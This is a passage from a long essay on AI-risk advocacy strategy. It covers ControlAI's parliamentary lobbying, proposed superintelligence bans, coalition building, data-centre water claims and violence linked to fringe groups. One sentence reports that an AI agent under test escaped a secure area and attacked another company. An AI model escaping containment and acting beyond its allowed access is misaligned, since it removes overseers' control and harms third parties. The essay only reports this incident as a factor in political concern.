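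Another commenter doubted that signing meant much. He counted 35 MPs among the 112 supporters and pointed out that 33 MPs had recently signed a parliamentary motion about chatbots. He then picked five of the MPs at random and searched for what they had said about AI. He found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. For the others, he found either nothing or remarks on topics such as deepfakes and the climate impact of data centres.

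Alfour replied that the article was meant to show that the experts had been wrong about the Overton window, not to report on ControlAI's impact. Alfour also said the critic had overlooked 150 briefings and two debates in the House of Lords. The critic apologised for forgetting the debates but noted that the Lords discuss five to ten subjects every working day.

The critic had the stronger argument, because Alfour claims that the experts were wrong and also accuses much of the AI safety community of diverting money and talent from an approach that works into research and quiet policy work that don't. To support that accusation, Alfour would have to show that ControlAI's approach works better than the alternatives. The critic also noticed that Ben Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Alfour had listed this kind of testing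 among the projects that distract people from informing politicians.

Alfour gave a better answer to a third commenter, who distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that costs companies a lot of money. He agreed that the campaign had obtained statements but no laws. He said he wanted a sequence of public actions, each harder and more important than the last, and outsiders can check whether that is happening.

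### What supporters did next

Besides signing, some supporters have publicly argued for a ban. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer urged the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Des Browne, a former defence secretary who signed the statement, argued for prohibition in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, writing that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that could "extinguish humanity" (Browne, 2026).

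lgonza counts 20 public statements about extinction risk that followed ControlAI's briefings. Even if each came from a different supporter, only 16% of the 125 had made one. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads the parliamentary campaign, does talk about existential risk. But when Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, asked her about the campaign, her idea of success also included "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI.

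According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Ranger, a Conservative who did not accept the premise, told the Lords on 3 February that most experts expect artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". ControlAI tells lawmakers to listen to experts, and Ranger also relied on experts, but different ones.

The first attempt at legislation, on 18 March 2026, was an amendment to a government cyber security bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, worked on it with the group. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems shut down in an emergency, such as a severe threat to critical infrastructure or human life. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it could become the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. The Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza wrote.

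On 8 September, Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI drafted. It would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems and create powers to monitor and restrict work leading towards them. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban, as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains. Bills introduced by individual MPs very rarely become law.

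Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, names five of them, and four were already on ControlAI's list in May. If most of the others were too, around three-quarters of the campaign's 93 supporters at Westminster agreed to a much more demanding request than the one they first signed. This is better evidence for Alfour's plan than the original signatures, because these lawmakers asked their own prime minister for a ban on a technology that companies are spending vast sums to build.

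The government refused, but Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was considering narrower measures on national security. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November.

It is hard to say how much of this movement ControlAI caused. Ahmed mentions two other events in explaining why politicians are worried. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic said that one of its models was too dangerous to release for general use. In July, OpenAI revealed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Some lawmakers would have taken an interest in AI risk without a briefing, but somebody still had to draft the bill and ask people to sign the letter.

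ControlAI has had less time in Canada, where one employee met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months. Andrea, writing for ControlAI, credits its work with bringing about a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. A hearing is harder to get than a signature, since a committee has to set aside time for it. But the witnesses Andrea lists include two from ControlAI and several from allied groups such as the Future of Life Institute, so the committee may have heard little disagreement about the danger.

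In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that violators could spend up to 20 years in prison. ControlAI has met staff at more than 90 congressional offices, but those meetings don't show that it prompted the bill. No country has yet passed such a ban.

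ControlAI also mostly talks to backbench MPs and peers, who can't decide the matter by themselves. They can embarrass a government and sometimes amend its bills, but ministers control most of Parliament's time. lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

### Stating fears plainly, or working as a moderate

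Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more general case for speaking plainly in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks people who fear that AI will kill everyone should say so, especially if they work in policy. He argues that listeners who sense that a speaker is ashamed to mention extinction conclude that it is a fringe worry, and that they are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious problem.

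Soares's evidence includes praise for his blunt book on superintelligence from people outside the field, such as Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. This evidence has the same weakness as ControlAI's list. Publishers print endorsements but not refusals, so the praise shows that some eminent people will listen, but not how many stopped listening.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that working as a moderate keeps his thinking accurate. He defines a moderate as someone who tries to get AI companies to adopt fairly cheap safety measures, and a radical as someone who tries to win public support for something drastic. Company staff often know more about their own systems than he does, and they won't spend much on his ideas, so he has to get the details right. A radical speaks mostly to people who can't spot a technical mistake, and supporters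 who like the conclusion have little reason to point one out.

The headline on ControlAI's home page, "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war", is the sort of error this predicts. The Center for AI Safety's statement named the two together as priorities but did not say that the risks were equally large. A researcher would probably object to the headline, but a lawmaker who had never heard of superintelligence would have no reason to.

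But moderates also get biased feedback. Company staff are good at catching technical mistakes, though they have an interest in believing that cheap measures will be enough. A moderate who wrongly agrees with them may hear no complaints. The best protection is probably to show one's reasoning to people who know the technology and don't work for the companies, which radicals can also do.

Soares and Shlegeris disagree less than it might seem, because Soares is mainly concerned with what people admit to believing and Shlegeris with what sort of change they work for. Someone could spend the week helping a company monitor its AI agents and still tell an MP that they put the chance of extinction at 20%. The two aims conflict when being frank would lose someone access to a company or an official. Staying quiet can then be a sensible tactic, but it has a downside for everyone else, because the official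 may take the silence as a sign that experts aren't worried.

Alfour goes further and says people in AI policy who believe in extinction risk are being dishonest if they don't make that belief abundantly clear. This is a moral argument, so it would hold even if softer messages won more votes. But campaigners can be honest about that belief and still choose what to mention first.

### The first sentence

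Social Change Lab's trial, described earlier, is the strongest evidence against opening with extinction when speaking to the public. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores aren't percentages of people. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so the study measured some behaviour as well as opinions.

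*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives. The paper recommends talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, in the expectation that this will create public demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. That last step is the least certain, because a voter angry about a data centre's water use may be satisfied when the company builds it somewhere else.

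The 2026 essay that drew attention to Social Change Lab's trial adds some weaker evidence. It contrasts the 300 people at PauseAI's London march with the 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in one Pennsylvania town. But marching takes much more time than signing a petition, and the essay picked a petition that succeeded. It also cites surveys in which the share of people worried about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years while campaigners talked more about extinction. Many other things changed over that period, so the surveys can't show whether the campaigners caused the fall or prevented a larger one.

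One set of experiments described in the same essay supports ControlAI. Hoes and Gilardi tested about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States and found that reading about existential risk made them more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Critics of the 2023 extinction statement had feared that it would draw attention away from those harms.

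The essay's writer thinks ControlAI is right to discuss extinction with lawmakers and objects only to making it the main message for the public. This distinction is sensible because a lawmaker in a meeting has time to ask questions, while most people will see only a sentence or two in passing.

ControlAI leads with extinction in public too, and this has brought it some committed supporters. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers have sent politicians over 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates directly produced five to ten signatures. Tens of thousands of people can care a great deal about a message that leaves most others unmoved. That may be enough to support a lobbying campaign, but it would not be enough to win a referendum or make AI a major issue in an election.

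Opening with a nearer harm can also raise doubts about a campaign's honesty. A commenter on Alfour's article accused ControlAI of exaggerating the danger of deepfakes in its earlier campaign because its real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and pointed to the arguments in its policy report. Campaigners can avoid this suspicion by opening only with harms they would want to prevent even if there were no risk of extinction, and by bringing up extinction before anyone asks.

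## Coalitions with people who have other worries about AI

Campaigners who fear extinction can join forces with people who already campaign about more immediate harms, such as those to do with jobs, children or data centres, without taking up those causes themselves. Each partner keeps its own reasons for the shared demand, so nobody has to defer to anyone else about how large the risk of extinction is. For example, a teachers' union can support a rule for pupils' sake even if it has no view on superintelligence.

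Groups worried about AI tried this twice in early 2026, with a march in London and a private meeting in New Orleans.

### The London march

On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI UK organised the march with several other groups, mainly Pull the Plug, which focuses on harm AI is already doing. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Extinction Rebellion co-founder Frieda Lurken started Pull the Plug with Harry Atkinson in late 2025. They want citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who hear evidence and deliberate, to make binding decisions about AI.

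The shared demand was narrow. On the sign-up page, PauseAI called on the head of every AI company to support "a pause in principle", which meant agreeing to stop if every competitor also stopped and independent auditors checked. An illustrator angry about AI copying her pictures and someone who expects AI to kill everyone could both ask for this. But it addressed almost none of the illustrator's complaint, since a company could agree to it and keep copying pictures until a pause began.

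The speeches and chants ranged much more widely. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone complained that the mood was mostly generic left-wing hostility to big tech. Another marcher, sayyesdono, complained in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* that the speakers and organisers indulged in too much "doomer" talk. Two people can't represent a crowd of 300, but one would expect both complaints if neither message dominated.

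The march ended with an assembly where small groups discussed their worries. Of the six people at the first marcher's table, three were mainly worried about extinction and three about other things. Another table reported that its point of agreement was that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. This is further reason to doubt the claim by PauseAI's leaders that participants converged on a pause.

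*One year of PauseAI UK* calls the march a great success, with the two main groups "represented in equal numbers", and says that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled about every seven months. Much of that growth may be due to the other group, Pull the Plug. If the numbers were equal, about 150 people came through PauseAI. Another attendee guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one, which would mean only about 75 came through PauseAI. One commenter thinks roughly that many attended a PauseAI protest outside Google DeepMind the previous summer. So the coalition drew a bigger crowd, but perhaps not many more people who came to support a pause.

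Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already said he thought he would back such a pause. By June, as da Rui and Fournes note, Anthropic had written that it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause. That is close to what the marchers wanted, though Anthropic had many other reasons to write it. PauseAI UK has since started building a coalition for a bill that would make AI developers liable for harm their systems cause.

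### The New Orleans meeting

In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that they didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room. The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists, and progressives who had once drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry because its staff had seen company interests take over similar meetings.

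The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute published on 4 March. It calls for off-switches on powerful AI systems, protection for children, labels on AI-generated content, legal liability for developers and, in the worst cases, criminal penalties for executives. Its endorsers include ControlAI, PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Yoshua Bengio.

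The endorsers also want the ban on superintelligence that the institute called for in October 2025, but ending their version would require scientists to agree only that superintelligence "can be done safely", not that it "will be". Researchers can judge that more easily, but it makes the ban weaker, because someone could still build superintelligence carelessly even if a safe way exists.

Extinction, data centres and copyright do not appear among the 33 principles. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, told Nguyen that the guests quickly agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, but the only weapons the published principles cover are weapons of mass destruction. The organisers' page for guests, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists staff from the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation, but neither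 organisation is among the endorsers.

Each of the 33 principles won the approval of at least 94% of those present, but that leaves room for a lot of disagreement about the full set. If every principle had 94% support and people's objections were independent, only 13% of the guests would have accepted all of them (0.94 to the power of 33). If the same few people had objected every time, 94% would have accepted them all. The organisers' draft allowed for disagreement by asking signatories to agree "with the spirit" of the principles, and one endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that some provisions on liability would need more work. Such flexibility makes it easier to sign honestly, but a legislator can't tell which principles a given signatory would fight for.

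The institute also commissioned a survey of 1,004 likely voters, in which 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proved it safe. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) explains that respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. That method shows which statement people prefer, but not whether they care enough to vote on it.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, has since appeared as a co-founder of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Sanders and Bannon would appear at an event with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Six months on, the alliance was still attracting prominent people but had not yet got a law passed.

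### The case for joining forces

A campaign about extinction alone starts with few supporters. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, told the magazine that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, similarly reasoned that her union could put only limited pressure on lawmakers about child safety by itself, but that they would be nervous if other unions, churches and some conservatives joined it.

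The best evidence for coalitions comes from 2025, when the US Senate considered a years-long ban on state regulation of AI. Ninety-nine senators voted to drop the proposal. Leicht, who opposes building a popular movement, credits the result to public opposition that Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn helped to channel. People who wanted state AI laws for different reasons all had to defeat the proposal first, and they could do that without agreeing on what the laws should be.

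Writing a new rule together is harder. Suppose a parent wants companies to test chatbots before release because one might encourage a child to kill himself, and a PauseAI volunteer wants tests because a model might help someone build a biological weapon. They can both demand "testing before release", and one agency could run both kinds of test. But a law that required only the first kind would satisfy the parent without addressing the volunteer's concern. Liability has a similar gap, because the threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to avoid harming a child but not to avoid causing human extinction, after which nobody would be left to sue.

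Different worries about AI support some of the same rules, but not all. Working out which rules they share takes knowledge of how AI systems and laws work, so most campaigners will need to defer to specialists on that question, even if they have deferred to nobody on the facts.

### Leicht's objections, and a group that split

Leicht also worries that leaders of AI campaigns will struggle to persuade supporters to replace outdated demands, because they have no shared measure of success. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. In AI, nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen, and some apparent victories could be harmful, such as companies keeping their most advanced models for internal use.

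He also expects other concerns to gradually take over the movement. People will join because they dislike big companies or fear for their jobs, and these concerns are easier to campaign on than extinction. If wealthy AI safety donors have helped start the movement, politicians will dismiss it as manufactured, and may dismiss genuine public concern as well. Opponents will also blame the movement's mistakes on researchers and policy experts who had nothing to do with it.

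Leicht wrote this in September 2025, and within months a group called Humans First had tested several of his predictions. One of the group's organisers told NBC News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated it and given it a loan (*MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*). McCoy led its left wing, and Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021, led its right wing. Its main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from big AI companies.

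In March 2026, about 75 people came to a Humans First meeting in a Manhattan church. During the meeting, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, shared Jordan Schachtel's Dossier article *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, which accused the group of being a front. Sacks's post got more than 21 million views. Schachtel complained that the group's website did not mention its founders. Kremer later denied that the group had taken money from Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire at the centre of the accusations. The members' worries may well have been genuine, but Leicht had predicted this attack almost exactly. Humans First could easily have weakened it by disclosing the loan and the founders' names on its website from the start.

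A month after the church meeting, the group announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives". Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the left and right "operate in completely different ways" (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). In May the group published a letter in which more than 60 Trump allies urged the president to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. By October its platform included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, 2026).

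Leicht was right that a stronger cause could take over. Visa restrictions fit an America First platform better than they fit concerns about AI safety. But the result was still of some use, because many safety campaigners want models to need government approval before release, and Trump is more likely to listen to his own allies than to the Center for AI Safety.

Leicht would prefer a variety of narrow groups, each speaking for people it clearly represents. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Encode endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and that alliance is closer to what he recommends than to the movement he fears. The teachers are still in a teachers' union and the evangelicals still answer to their churches, so neither side can take over a common organisation. Humans First put both wings under one name and lasted about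 a month as a joint effort. These are only two cases, but they suggest that partners should make shared demands while keeping their organisations separate.

### When partners use the same words differently

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a subtler problem, which he called a "conflationary alliance". He had asked about 30 people what they meant by "consciousness". They described quite different things, including self-awareness, the experience of pleasure and pain, and a sense of purpose, but nearly all of them thought consciousness was valuable. Each person gains when others praise the word, so nobody has much reason to ask what the others mean by it.

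"Human control", one of the Declaration's main demands, could work the same way. A trade unionist might mean that a manager, not an algorithm, should decide whom to fire, while Bengio worries about whether people could shut down a system more intelligent than they are. A law on automated dismissals would satisfy the unionist without addressing Bengio's worry, yet a politician could truthfully claim to have delivered human control. Partners can check for this by exchanging written lists of what each would count as winning. London's organisers partly did this when they spelled out what "a pause in principle" meant.

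Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK heard a related objection when he asked people in AI safety what they thought of marching with Pull the Plug. One replied that the most helpful policies are radical, such as strict limits on how many advanced chips a private individual may own, or a pause negotiated with China. This person argued that governments will adopt such measures only if the people involved have a roughly accurate picture of the danger, and that talk of present harms mostly distracts from explaining it.

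A made-up example shows what the objection gets right. Suppose 10% of voters want a pause because they fear extinction and another 40% because they fear for their jobs, so half of voters support a pause. If the government then offers workers generous protection that satisfies three-quarters of the second group, support falls to 20%, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

But 20% is still twice what the first group had alone, and not everyone involved needs the same understanding. The officials who negotiate a treaty and decide how to verify it have to know what they are trying to prevent, but a voter who writes to her MP because her son can't find work doesn't. The objection is therefore strong against a coalition that replaces explanation, but much weaker against one that leaves some partners free to keep explaining. It is also weak when the demand is modest. For example, people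 could oppose a ban on state AI laws without understanding superintelligence.

### PauseAI's safeguards

Da Rui and Fournes list capture among the ways PauseAI could fail, and they describe capture as "Reversible by design". Each national chapter accepts a charter and a common set of public positions. The international organisation licenses the PauseAI name to the chapter and can withdraw it. In June 2026 the organisation was still setting up the system to take back websites and social media accounts as well.

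These are sensible protections against a chapter that goes its own way, but they don't give PauseAI control over what partners such as Pull the Plug say. They also do little about who joins. A volunteer who helped found PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. If those members eventually choose the leaders, the people who can revoke a licence may also have drifted away from the focus on extinction.

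PauseAI also relies on a single fixed demand. PauseAI UK regards having that demand in the organisation's name as a safeguard against constant short-term temptations to water it down. The London march supports this, because the joint demand was still for a pause even though many marchers had come about something else. But it is hard for a group to protect itself well against capture and also stay free to change its demands. The name makes Leicht's other problem worse, because PauseAI's leaders say they would switch to a better policy if they found one, and that would be embarrassing for an organisation called PauseAI.

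They promise to keep their distance from general hostility to AI, but they seem less consistent about this. In London, their supporters marched alongside people whose placards had nothing but curses against AI. Their recent campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" is a better model. It starts from a common worry, and its slogan makes clear that the campaigners have a larger one.

### Data-centre water and an ally's mistakes

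Marchers in London often mentioned the water that data centres use. The marcher who expected extinction called such worries "dumb". Whether that is fair depends on the specific claim about water.

The popular claim that AI uses a bottle of water to write an email comes from a 2024 estimate by the Washington Post and researchers at the University of California, Riverside, who put a 100-word email written by GPT-4 at 519 millilitres. In 2025 Google reported 0.26 millilitres for a typical text prompt to its Gemini model, about 2,000 times less. The Riverside researchers included water used by power stations, while Google counted only cooling at its data centres. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed 66 billion litres directly in 2023 and another 800 billion, about 12 times as much, through their electricity. Adding water for electricity in the same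 proportion raises Google's figure to 3.4 millilitres, less than a teaspoon. The two companies' models differ, and some requests take far more computing than others, but a bottle per email now looks much too high for ordinary use.

The national total is harder to sum up. American golf courses used roughly 2 trillion litres of water in 2020. That is about 30 times what data centres consumed directly in 2023, but only a little over twice their total when the water used to generate their electricity is included. Companies have built many more data centres since. Local use can also be high. In 2021 Google's data centres used more than a quarter of all the water in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, so residents there had good reason to worry.

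Suppose a speaker at a joint march tells the crowd that every email uses a bottle of water. Her coalition partner has a decent case for not correcting her. The partner didn't make the claim, a public correction would give opponents an easy headline, and an ally who feels patronised may not come back, especially if the partner uses the marcher's word, "dumb".

The case for correcting her is stronger when the partner's own message is about extinction. Hardly anyone in the crowd can check whether superintelligence would kill them, so they have to judge whether the campaigners are reliable. They can look up water use, and if the campaign let a false number pass because it helped, they have a reason to doubt its other claims.

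The partner should first check that the ally's number is wrong, since people who campaign about extinction are not experts on water. It can then raise the error privately and suggest a true claim that makes the same point, such as the one about The Dalles. If the number is in a joint leaflet or press release, the partner should refuse to sign until someone fixes it. If a reporter asks, the partner should give the right figure. It has no duty to check everything an ally posts.

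The journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) shows that a correction need not be a disaster. Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Chile could use more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. Andy Masley, a blogger, pointed out that a unit error had made the figure about a thousand times too high, and Hao publicly acknowledged the mistake. Residents who opposed the project had a real grievance even without the incorrect figure, and Google had announced in 2024 that it would redesign the site to use air cooling.

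Allies can also need correcting on smaller things. A volunteer wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) that "thousands" had joined the London march, but PauseAI (2026) itself reported just over 300. If PauseAI exaggerated what experts believe, Pull the Plug's supporters would be equally entitled to ask for a correction.

### When a coalition fits

The Chilean case also shows why a shared opponent isn't enough for a coalition. Someone who opposed the data centre because of its water use could be satisfied with air cooling, which would do nothing for someone who wanted to slow AI down. A coalition needs a demand that serves each partner's goal. Otherwise a government or company can satisfy one partner and ignore the other.

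A coalition should also choose a demand that won't soon need changing. A single group can sometimes persuade its members to accept a new policy, but a coalition has to renegotiate with every partner, some of whom joined only because of the old wording. This is a reason to demand a broad principle or the defeat of a bad law rather than a technical threshold that may be out of date in two years.

No partner should have to endorse a claim it thinks is false. Partners can disagree about how likely extinction is, as long as their joint statements don't commit any of them to an estimate they reject.

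| Demand | Helps whatever the reason | Will not soon need changing | Nobody endorses what they think false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep states free to regulate AI (2025) | Yes | Yes, though Congress can try again | Yes |
| "A pause in principle" (London) | Partly: it does little about present harms | Yes, because it sets no technical threshold | Yes for the demand, but not for every speech and chant |
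| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Depends on the principle | Yes as principles, less clear once they become bills | Mostly, since signatories could add reservations |
| Politicians refuse AI companies' money (Humans First) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Block a data centre over its water use | No: better cooling satisfies one side | No | Only if the figures are right |

Humans First met all three conditions and still fell apart, so a good demand is not enough to hold a coalition together. Its partners also had to share staff, a name and a style of campaigning. Even child safety became divisive once it was put into a bill. Spitfire News reports that Kremer's wing pressed Florida's legislature to require a parent's permission before children could open accounts with chatbot companions. People who object to age checks and digital identity cards opposed the bill, including some who would otherwise be natural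 allies against big AI companies.

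## Stop AI and the effect of radical groups on everyone else's credibility

PauseAI chose to march with Pull the Plug, but it had no control over Stop AI, which had a similar cause. Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to hold peaceful but illegal protests, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman. The two men launched Stop AI in 2024 to demand a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence.

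Police arrested three members of Stop AI, including Reichstadter, in February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That September he went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In November a public defender climbed on stage during an interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and served him with a subpoena in the protesters' case.

Stop AI also targeted people who share its fears. According to Transformer's guide to the protest groups, one of its protesters took the stage at an effective altruism conference in February 2025 and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. In April a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio. The group also criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky online, although he had refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because it asked for too little. Both men share Stop AI's central claim that superintelligence could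 kill everyone, so damaging their credibility also weakens the group's own case.

### The lockdown at OpenAI

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in its San Francisco offices to stay inside. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* quoted an internal message warning that someone from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". According to Goldman, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". OpenAI's security team said it saw no sign of an active threat, and no attack followed. Kirchner had posted hours earlier that he no longer belonged to Stop AI. He was still missing in April 2026, and no court appears to have tested the allegations.

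Stop AI named him publicly and said he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money, had renounced nonviolence, and had left the victim afraid that he might get a weapon. The group said it had blocked the funds, told the police, warned the AI companies and expelled him. It dealt with its co-founder responsibly, but its statement ended, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A reader on an effective altruism forum thought that was badly out of place on a day when hundreds of people had reason to fear him.

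PauseAI US condemned the threat and set out its own precautions. Volunteers sign a commitment to nonviolence and to obeying the law, organisers reject signs with images such as blood, and someone makes sure the protesters don't obstruct the sidewalk. PauseAI US said it had never worked with Stop AI, but disclosed that it had held a protest with Kirchner in February 2024, before Stop AI existed. Disclosing this was sensible, since a critic would probably have found it anyway.

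### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, after he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged*, 2026). Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and listed names and addresses (U.S. Department of Justice, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

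He faces federal charges as well as state charges that include attempted murder. Newsday (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His lawyer later said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that the suspect posted 34 messages on the group's public Discord server over about two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI says he held no role, attended no events and joined no campaigns. One post from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," which could also have referred to peaceful action such as a petition. He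 had also joined Stop AI's online forum, where he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting after someone told him it would.

After the attack on Sam Altman's home, PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Stop AI said its current leaders were "deeply committed to nonviolence in both actions and statements". Anthony Aguirre, the CEO of the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

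In its statement, PauseAI also defended itself by citing Stuart Russell for the view that concern about advanced AI is the consensus among the field's foremost experts. That claim is defensible if "concern" means that the risk deserves serious attention. But it also put researchers' names into a statement about a firebombing, which could help PauseAI more than it could help the researchers.

People drew opposite conclusions about what leads someone to violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI "panic", told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. PauseAI argued that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because frightened people would otherwise act alone, and Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued much the same. Both explanations are plausible, but one case can't show which is right,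 particularly if the suspect was psychotic. He had access to two groups that offered peaceful activities, but neither seems to have drawn him in.

A warning that may be true is still worth giving, even if Weiss-Blatt is right about some listeners. The risk that someone will react violently is a good reason to avoid exaggeration and to say plainly that violence is wrong. Altman himself wrote after the attack that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

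### Experiments on radical flanks

A radical group can change how much support moderate groups with the same cause receive, which social scientists call the radical flank effect. The effect can be positive, if the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, or negative, if people blame them for what the radicals do.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) is the best-known experimental evidence for a positive effect. Its two online experiments had 2,772 participants in total. Everyone read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate one. The researchers varied whether the first group's aims were radical or moderate, and whether its tactics were, but kept the description of the second group the same.

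In the first experiment, on animal rights, the radical tactics included blocking traffic, dousing meat trucks with blood and, in some cases, advocating violence against farmers. In the second, on climate, activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

| Support for the moderate group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics | Difference in standard deviations |
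| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal rights experiment | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Climate experiment (different scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 | 0.14 |

An effect of 0.14 is small. It means the average person who had read about radical tactics supported the moderates more strongly than about 56% of those who hadn't did. The radicals lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, support for the group fell from 3.94 to 2.99 when it used radical tactics. Neither experiment found any loss of support for the broader cause.

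A radical group's aims had almost no effect on the popularity of moderates. The moderate climate group was no more popular when the radical group demanded an end to all fossil fuels within a year than when it called for phasing out some uses over 15 years. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public takes actions more seriously than mission statements.

They also warn that their design favours a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which encourages a comparison. Someone who hears about a radical group in April and a moderate one in June may remember only that activists on this subject are dangerous.

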